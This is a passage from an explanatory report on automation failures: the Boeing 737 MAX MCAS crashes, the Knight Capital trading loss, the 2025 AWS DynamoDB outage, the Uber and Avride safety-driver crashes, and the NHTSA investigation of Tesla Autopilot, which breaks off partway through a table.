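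This classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice the moving trim wheel, the change in the flight path or the force on the column. Boeing also assumed that they would trim back at once and, if the movement continued, follow the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had allowed three seconds for a correct response from crews who did not know the system existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

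Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The NTSB criticised this test because it left out the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On all three flights with a false reading, the control column also vibrated and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The test pilots faced none of this, so they could much more easily identify the stabiliser as the problem. Boeing replied that it had wanted to test the response to the movement, whatever the cause. But a pilot has to find the problem before responding to it, and the cause determines how hard that is. The Los Angeles Times reported that Boeing also never simulated MCAS activating repeatedly.

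The NTSB noted that the three crews responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. In seven recommendations, it asked the FAA, among other things, to make manufacturers test for these effects and to require cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

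Pilots also lacked information that might have helped them meet the assumption. Neither the flight manual nor their training covered MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing rejected a light that would have shown when MCAS was active. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on the Lion Air aircraft. The committee's staff found that Boeing had a commercial motive for saying little about MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify for the MAX with "Level B" training, which does not require a simulator. The Ethiopian captain's training in the differences between the two models was a computer course.

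### Delegated certification

The FAA has to certify an aircraft before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, the vice president responsible for the safety of commercial aircraft also led the unit that did this work for the FAA. Delegation lets the FAA use the manufacturer's expertise instead of duplicating it, but also makes the FAA dependent on what the manufacturer chooses to disclose.

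Disclosure about MCAS was incomplete. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not submitted required documents and that the FAA had not adequately overseen the design. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing cited MCAS's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence for regulators, although the MAX version differed in important ways. The Phnom Penh Post reported that a Boeing test pilot had described MCAS in 2016 text messages as "running rampant" in a simulator.

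The House committee's Democratic staff wrote in its report that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The staff replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft model within five months proved that the rules were flawed.

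The NTSB's findings partly support both sides. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, and it contained no clear instructions for accounting for multiple alerts. Fuller disclosure might have led an FAA engineer to question the use of a single sensor. But the FAA had no established method for checking whether ordinary pilots could do what Boeing expected of them.

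### Whether better-trained crews would have coped

Some pilots and investigators think this criticism of Boeing and the FAA understates the responsibility of the crews and airlines. The crew on the previous Lion Air flight faced the same fault and landed safely. Roger Cox, a former NTSB investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why that crew could cope and the next could not. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, argues that blaming the design obscures the need for better training.

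Investigators also disagreed about this. Ethiopia's final report named only MCAS as the probable cause of the second crash. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments, which Ethiopia had left out of the report, and said the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. French investigators also published separate comments, according to Flightradar24.

This criticism has some merit. Both crews made mistakes that mattered, such as trimming too briefly, and the Ethiopian pilots left the engines near take-off power. Indonesia's investigators concluded that training would have helped crews recognise the fault, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. They also found that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults. They listed nine contributing factors in all. According to Molloy's summary of their view in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing set events in motion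 that would not have ended in a crash without the other factors.

Even so, the successful flight is weak evidence that an ordinary crew would have coped, because a third pilot, who did not have to fly the aircraft, found the answer. Experience alone does not explain the difference. Both pilots of flight 610 had more than 4,000 hours on the 737, while the first officer of flight 302, who suggested the cutout switches, had only 361 flying hours in total.

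Better training would probably have improved the pilots' chances, especially if it had covered MCAS, which Boeing had decided to leave out. The NTSB did not judge the pilots' actions in its 2019 report. It noted that industry experts generally want aircraft designed so that any human error has limited consequences, but with MCAS, releasing a trim switch a few seconds too early could be fatal.

### What would have prevented the crashes

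Correct output from the software would have saved both aircraft. The two sensors differed by about 21 degrees on one flight and up to 59 degrees on the other, so software that compared them could have detected the disagreement and not moved the stabiliser. The pilots would still have had the stick shaker and the conflicting displays, but the earlier Lion Air crew had flown to Jakarta with both.

A hard limit on MCAS would probably have prevented both crashes, even with the false reading. If MCAS could have activated only once, the Lion Air captain's first full correction would have lasted, and the Ethiopian captain could have kept trimming until the aircraft was easy to hold. Boeing could have set such a limit beforehand with little effort.

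Unlike the Therac-25's operators, the pilots had time to stop the machine, but they had to diagnose an undisclosed system while dealing with several false warnings. As the last safeguard, they prevented a crash on only one of the three flights where the system activated wrongly. In experiments, people monitoring automation also often miss its errors.

Programmed automation was enough to cause these deaths. As with the landing rule at Warsaw, engineers could have found the danger by reading the rules, which showed that MCAS depended on one sensor and could activate again after each correction by the pilots. Being able to read the rules did not prevent the accidents, because the people who assessed MCAS relied on the pilots to make up for its weaknesses.

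### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now always overcome its effect by pulling on the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and pilot training. The European regulator, EASA, began its own review with MCAS but soon extended the review to the entire flight control system and how pilots interact with it.

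In its first four years back in service, the MAX had no further crashes attributed to MCAS. Boeing made these changes together, so the record cannot show how much each contributed.

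## Automation in networks: Knight Capital in 2012 and the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had some limits on individual orders in its trading software but none on their sum. On 1 August 2012 the software cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Boeing left a similar gap in MCAS, limiting how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation but not in total. In October 2025 a fault in an automated system disrupted much of Amazon's cloud business for over 14 hours. The Knight and Amazon systems were both programmed and acted through networks, and in each case the damage went far beyond the machine where the fault began.

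### Old code on one of eight servers

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and filled each one by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated the accident, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

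Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved this counter to an earlier point in the program. They did not retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function the software ran. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

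Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. Releasing the code in stages could reveal little because the exchange's programme had not yet started.

### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01 a.m. Knight's systems began sending a group of staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The group received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

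After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive this information. In Leveson's control loop, SMARS was a controller without feedback about the process it controlled. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of about 19,000 per order.

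Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding it collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the account's limit, which they had to remember. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, and some of its figures were wrong.

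Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they undid the latest change, a sensible first response to a sudden software fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But customers' orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers began running Power Peg as well.

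When Knight finally stopped the orders, it had traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of them and had a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight's own trading had moved the prices. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reports that the losses apparently arose because Knight drove up the prices of shares as it bought them, then sold them for less than it had paid.

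The $440 million in that headline was the firm's estimate on the day after the accident, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing* (2012). In October, Knight raised the total to $461.1 million, of which $457.6 million was trading losses, as WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reported. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, gives $468.1 million, including legal and professional costs. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) still uses the early estimate when it applies a formula for expected loss to the case.

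Knight survived only because a group of investors provided $400 million. In return, they received stock convertible into 73 percent of the company, according to Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*.

### The market access rule

A rule that might have contained the loss was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why the regulator wanted automatic limits that act before a trade. An algorithm can place 1,000 orders a second. If each is for 300 shares at $20, a fault that goes unnoticed for two minutes produces 120,000 orders worth $720 million, so someone who checks completed trades will usually catch it too late.

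The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) contains the rule itself. It requires brokers to have controls that reject two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others

Knight's limits did not meet these requirements. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. A separate price control did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses became too large, so an automatic stop was well within the firm's ability.

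A rough calculation suggests that a working cap would have prevented most of Knight's loss. Knight built up positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average, and lost about 7 percent of their value. At that pace, SMARS would have passed the $2 million limit within a second, and the same percentage loss would have been around $140,000. A firm of Knight's size would have needed a much higher limit for all its trading together, but even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders in under a minute, with a loss of perhaps $7 million. The actual loss would probably have been lower, since smaller trades move prices less. The cap would have had to count orders still waiting at the exchanges, which Knight's position limits did not include.

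Knight's managers had also missed chances to find the gap. Its compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect, but mainly listed the existing ones and checked that they worked. Nobody asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system and did not consider whether others could send mistaken orders.

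Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### Limits that were too high

The rule does not specify an amount. According to Mondaq, SEC staff said in 2014 that each broker must choose its limits using "reasonable business judgment". A low limit blocks some legitimate orders, so brokers have a commercial reason to set it high.

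Merrill Lynch set some of its trading limits so high that they had no effect. The bank disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). For one stock, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, although only about 79,000 traded on a normal day. Markets Media reported that other trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which the bank cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

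A limit can also stop part of a mistake. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, according to the FCA, the British financial regulator, and sent the other $189 billion to an algorithm to sell over the rest of the day. By the time the trader tried to cancel, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. LBC's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* (2024) quotes the FCA's finding that Citigroup had no "hard block" to reject the whole order.

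FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds firms with unreasonable limits. One broker had set a limit at 500 percent of a stock's average daily volume and later cut it to 30 percent, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The rule makes automatic limits a legal duty, but regulators have often found them too loose to work, usually after an error has reached the market.

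### The empty address record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its most popular group of data centres is in Northern Virginia, and many services there depend on a database called DynamoDB. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.

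AWS has to change these records constantly as machines fail or it adds new ones. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of records, far too many to update by hand. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two programs that update them. A Planner periodically draws up a plan listing which machines should receive traffic, and an Enactor writes the plan into the directory. For reliability, AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations.

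On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it. Unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes very old plans. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
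4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use. This removed every address from the record.

This was a race condition, like the editing fault in the Therac-25. In both systems, a check ran too early to catch a critical change. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, new connections to DynamoDB through this address began to fail, although the database itself had not broken down. The deletion had also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not correct the error.

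### Why recovery needed people

Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes. They had to repair some internal connections and tools that the outage had disabled before they could restore the DNS records at 2:25 a.m. By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers.

EC2's management software holds a temporary "lease" on each physical server, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. Customers' running machines were unaffected, but EC2 cannot start a new machine on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. This took so long that leases timed out again before it could finish, which added to the queue.

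AWS had no procedure for this situation. After several attempts, engineers limited the incoming requests and restarted selected management servers. By 5:28 a.m., every physical server had a lease again. New machines were then slow to connect properly until 10:36 a.m. because of a backlog of network settings.

That delay caused another automatic system to remove working machines from service. AWS uses load balancers to distribute traffic among machines, and regular health checks remove any that appear faulty. Some new machines failed the checks only because their network settings had not arrived. The software removed them, put them back when they passed and removed them again. The extra load slowed the checks, and the software began to take whole locations out of service. Like MCAS, the software acted repeatedly on a false reading. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which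 brought the working machines back into use. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., though restoring some customers' data-analysis systems took until the next morning.

### Speed, identical copies and shared dependence

A networked system can do damage before anyone understands what is happening. Knight's software took on millions of dollars of shares a second, and AWS's software removed the addresses for DynamoDB almost instantly. Recovery took much longer because engineers had to find the fault and then deal with everything that had failed in the meantime.

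Copies of the same software also tend to fail together. A spare server protects against a broken disk, but it has the same programming errors as the original. The AWS fault was a race between copies of the Enactor, so it could not have happened with only one. At Knight, the trouble began because one server differed from the rest, and the engineers' repair then put the same defective code on all eight. On a network, one set of inputs can reach every copy within minutes. Boeing's aircraft also shared software, but a faulty sensor had to trigger it on each one separately.

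A fault in a shared service can affect people who may not know that they rely on it. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Some AWS customers in other parts of the world could not log in. Users of one data-analysis service could not run certain queries anywhere, because the service looked up user groups in Virginia. AWS's customer support switched to another region as planned, but a subsystem then returned invalid account data, which locked customers out of their support cases for almost three hours.

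AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* records an earlier DynamoDB fault that also disrupted services that depended on it, and SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that an outage in the same region four years earlier had also begun with DNS errors. InfoQ (2025) reported that the October 2025 outage renewed a debate about whether companies should spread their systems over several regions or leave public clouds. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from Virginia were delayed. But the failed logins and queries in other regions show that a second region helps only if it does not depend on the first.

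### What would have prevented the harm

| Question | Knight Capital | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Would a correct output have prevented it? | Yes. A working counter or the new code on the eighth server would have been enough. | Yes, that night. The weakness in EC2's recovery would have remained. |
| Would a hard limit have prevented it? | It would have stopped nearly all of the loss. | Probably. The software could have refused to delete a plan in use or publish an empty record. |
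| Could a person have stopped it? | Yes before the market opened, and in part afterwards. | No, but people shortened the outage. |
| Could programmed automation have done the same? | Yes, it did. | Yes, it did. |

Knight's staff had better opportunities to intervene than the people in the other accidents. A second technician could have compared the eight servers in the days before the accident, and the emails arrived up to an hour and a half before the market opened. Once trading began, the staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing the cause, but nobody had told them when to do it. Disconnecting it after ten minutes might have saved most of the money, although the firm would still have lost far more than with an automatic cap.

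People at AWS could not realistically have approved each change in advance because the records change too often. Nobody could have intervened between the deletion and the failure either. People were essential afterwards because the automatic systems had reached states their designers had not planned for.

AWS responded by disabling the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the race condition and add protection against faulty plans before turning them back on. It also announced tests of EC2's recovery and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Because that limit restricts what the automation can do, it should help regardless of what causes the next false reading. AWS described most of these measures as plans and gave no date for restarting the automation, so its account is not evidence that they have worked.

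## Test cars with a safety driver: Uber in 2018 and Avride in 2026

Neither Knight Capital nor Amazon had assigned anyone to watch the faulty software from moment to moment. Companies that test automated cars on public roads usually assign a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel while the software drives and is supposed to take over when it makes a mistake.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an automated vehicle, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the website of an Arizona law journal. The fullest account is the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

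### How the software predicted movement

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped, and Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a "goal" typical of its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane.

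Three rules in this process contributed to the crash:

- When an object's classification changed, the software ignored its previous positions and treated it as new.
- An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could predict that such a person would cross only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and observed them moving.

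### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, over 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
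| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the previous two predictions | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
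| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | | The safety driver turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The sensors had tracked her the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane. But the software discarded those positions each time it reclassified her. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, the software treated her as a vehicle or bicycle that would follow its lane.

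### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

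If the danger remained after one second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those two limits. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was a little over 20 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked immediately and as hard as both limits allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because its braking could increase only slowly. Uber later allowed braking to increase four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 25 mph. The car needed to predict her path earlier to stop in time.

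### Learned errors and programmed choices

A learned component probably caused the changing classifications. The NTSB says that developing automated driving systems relies on machine learning, but it does not specify which parts of Uber's software were learned. It considers identifying objects difficult for any automated car and thinks Uber should have prepared for mistakes.

The rules for predicting paths, the limits on braking and the lack of a goal for pedestrians outside crosswalks were all programmed choices. The last is hard to excuse because Uber knew about such pedestrians. Its safety drivers met them routinely, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

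Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, in which it had changed both object recognition and the rules. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Correct output would therefore have saved her, though a simulation of a known accident is an easy test for software revised in response to it.

Volvo had equipped the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

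Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove a standard XC90 towards a dummy with a bicycle on a test track, and the car either avoided it or slowed considerably. Volvo's braking was an active constraint and, like the protective circuits in the Therac-20, worked independently of the software that made the mistake. After the crash, Uber got both systems to work together by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on priorities.

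Much simpler automation, such as ordinary cruise control, could also have killed Herzberg if the driver had been looking at a phone. However, a driver who has to steer is less likely to watch a television show than one whose car steers and brakes by itself.

### What the safety driver was doing

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car showed that, while the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity at that time.

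An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The street lighting was adequate, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. A driver who first saw her as the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, would have had to brake hard within 1.9 seconds. The software recognised the emergency too late for the driver to brake in time, so the driver had to detect the danger unaided.

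Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road, and a second person in the passenger seat recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the driver stopped watching. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

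Uber could have checked on its drivers with the camera in the car but seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones, dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. More drivers had probably broken the ban, since Uber usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

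Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety and had no experience in safety management.

### Who was to blame

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors:

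- It did not assess safety risks adequately.
- It did not supervise its drivers effectively.
- It had no adequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails.

The agency also named Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement.

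Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Associated Press). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

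*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash to introduce the moral crumple zone, a concept now common in discussions of automation. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control over the automated system. This protects the technology's reputation and diverts attention from the people who designed and managed it. Elish's main examples are older, including the accident at Three Mile Island. Newspapers blamed the operators, although the control room had no direct display of the water level they needed to know, and managers had left a recurring fault with clogged filters unrepaired.

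The case against applying this idea to Tempe is that Vasquez had a clear duty and the means to carry it out. Uber banned phones, and Arizona law bars drivers from watching video. She had a clear view and a working brake pedal, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments. The law journal post asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an attentive driver would not have needed to. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, stressed in a separate statement that she knew phones were banned. He also blamed Uber's management and called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

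The objection is right about Vasquez's duty, but that duty did not make it reasonable for Uber to rely on her. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second person from the car and programmed its software to leave emergencies to the driver. Each decision made her attention more important, yet Uber did little to ensure it, even though it knew from its own disciplinary cases that some drivers used their phones. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone therefore fits the unequal consequences for Vasquez and Uber better than it fits her control of the car. Her conviction also did not make the next safety driver more attentive.

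### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber's software now kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer waited a second before emergency braking.

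These measures addressed the causes the investigators had found, but by November 2019 Uber was testing them only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. Driving there without incident could not show whether the measures would work at the higher speeds driven in Tempe.

Regulators changed less. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, to require companies testing automated cars to submit safety plans, and to evaluate the plans. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. Arizona still had no special requirements for test cars with a person inside, so another company could legally have tested there just as Uber had.

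### Avride's crashes in Texas

Avride, a start-up with about 200 automated cars, has offered rides to the public in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. It keeps a safety driver in every car on public roads. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry (PE26003) into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety driver behind the wheel. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

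NHTSA reviewed a video of each crash. Its *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened the inquiry, reports that Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down for stopped or slow vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency thought this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

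On 19 August, Avride filed a recall of the software in 223 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) records that Avride attributed the fault to the software making inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". Avride did not disclose whether a learned component was responsible. Its filing refers to 21 incidents between December and April, five more than NHTSA had counted, and does not explain the difference.

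Avride also stated that the car could move sideways too suddenly for the safety driver to prevent a collision. If this is correct, an Avride driver could have watched the road closely and still reacted too late, whereas Vasquez could have stopped the Uber car if she had been watching. A second person in the Avride car would not help much either.

Avride's explanation fits the other crashes less well. A driver can usually see a stopped vehicle or a stationary object well before reaching it and has time to intervene, unless the car seems until the last moment to be about to slow down or steer around it. NHTSA has not published what the safety drivers were looking at or when they tried to intervene, so inattention remains possible.

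We cannot tell from these crashes how often safety drivers fail, because when a safety driver brakes in time, there is usually no crash to report. Uber's earlier record has the same problem. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. This could mean that the software rarely made dangerous mistakes or that safety drivers corrected most of them. To find out which, we would need to know how often drivers took over and what would have happened if they had not. Experiments on how well people monitor automation can control for this selection bias.

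Avride responded mainly by limiting what the software could do. Three updates released between January and March 2026 restricted sideways movements and blocked a lane change when the system identified a possible conflict with other traffic. These limits still depend on the car detecting the other vehicle. Another update that summer added a collision warning for safety drivers, which may give them slightly more time to react.

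Avride says the updates corrected the fault on every affected car by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its inquiry. According to The Machine Record, Avride has also said that incidents have become less frequent relative to the distance driven. The Machine Record lists one more Avride crash in Austin in May, but the entry does not establish who caused it, so it is not evidence that the updates failed. The recall covers only sideways movements, but NHTSA's inquiry also concerns cars that did not slow down for vehicles ahead or that hit stationary objects.

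## Cars supervised by their owners: Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Uber and Avride paid people to supervise their test cars. Tesla leaves the job to the people who buy its cars, and usually only the car checks whether they are doing it.

Tesla has sold two systems that the driver must supervise, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. FSD also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must take over when they fail. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the driver as the operator of the car, who must pay attention to the road and keep their hands on the wheel whenever Autosteer is on.

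Learned components interpret the camera images and sometimes miss things, so the car has to make sure the driver is watching the road. At first it did this by measuring torque, the slight turning force a hand exerts on the steering wheel. Tesla later added checks with a cabin camera, which some older cars lack.

Such a check is meant to work like an interlock, letting the system drive only while the driver is paying attention. But torque shows only that a hand is on the wheel, and a driver can keep a hand there while reading a phone.

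### What investigators found in 956 crashes

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. It expanded the investigation in June 2022 under the number EA22002 and closed it in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary, sets aside 489 of these. In some the data were insufficient, and in others another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

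| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The car hit something in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering turned off Autosteer, and the car left the road |

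Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal, and 14 people died in them.

Investigators examined 143 of the frontal collisions in detail, using video and data from the cars. In 109, they could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before the impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
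|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
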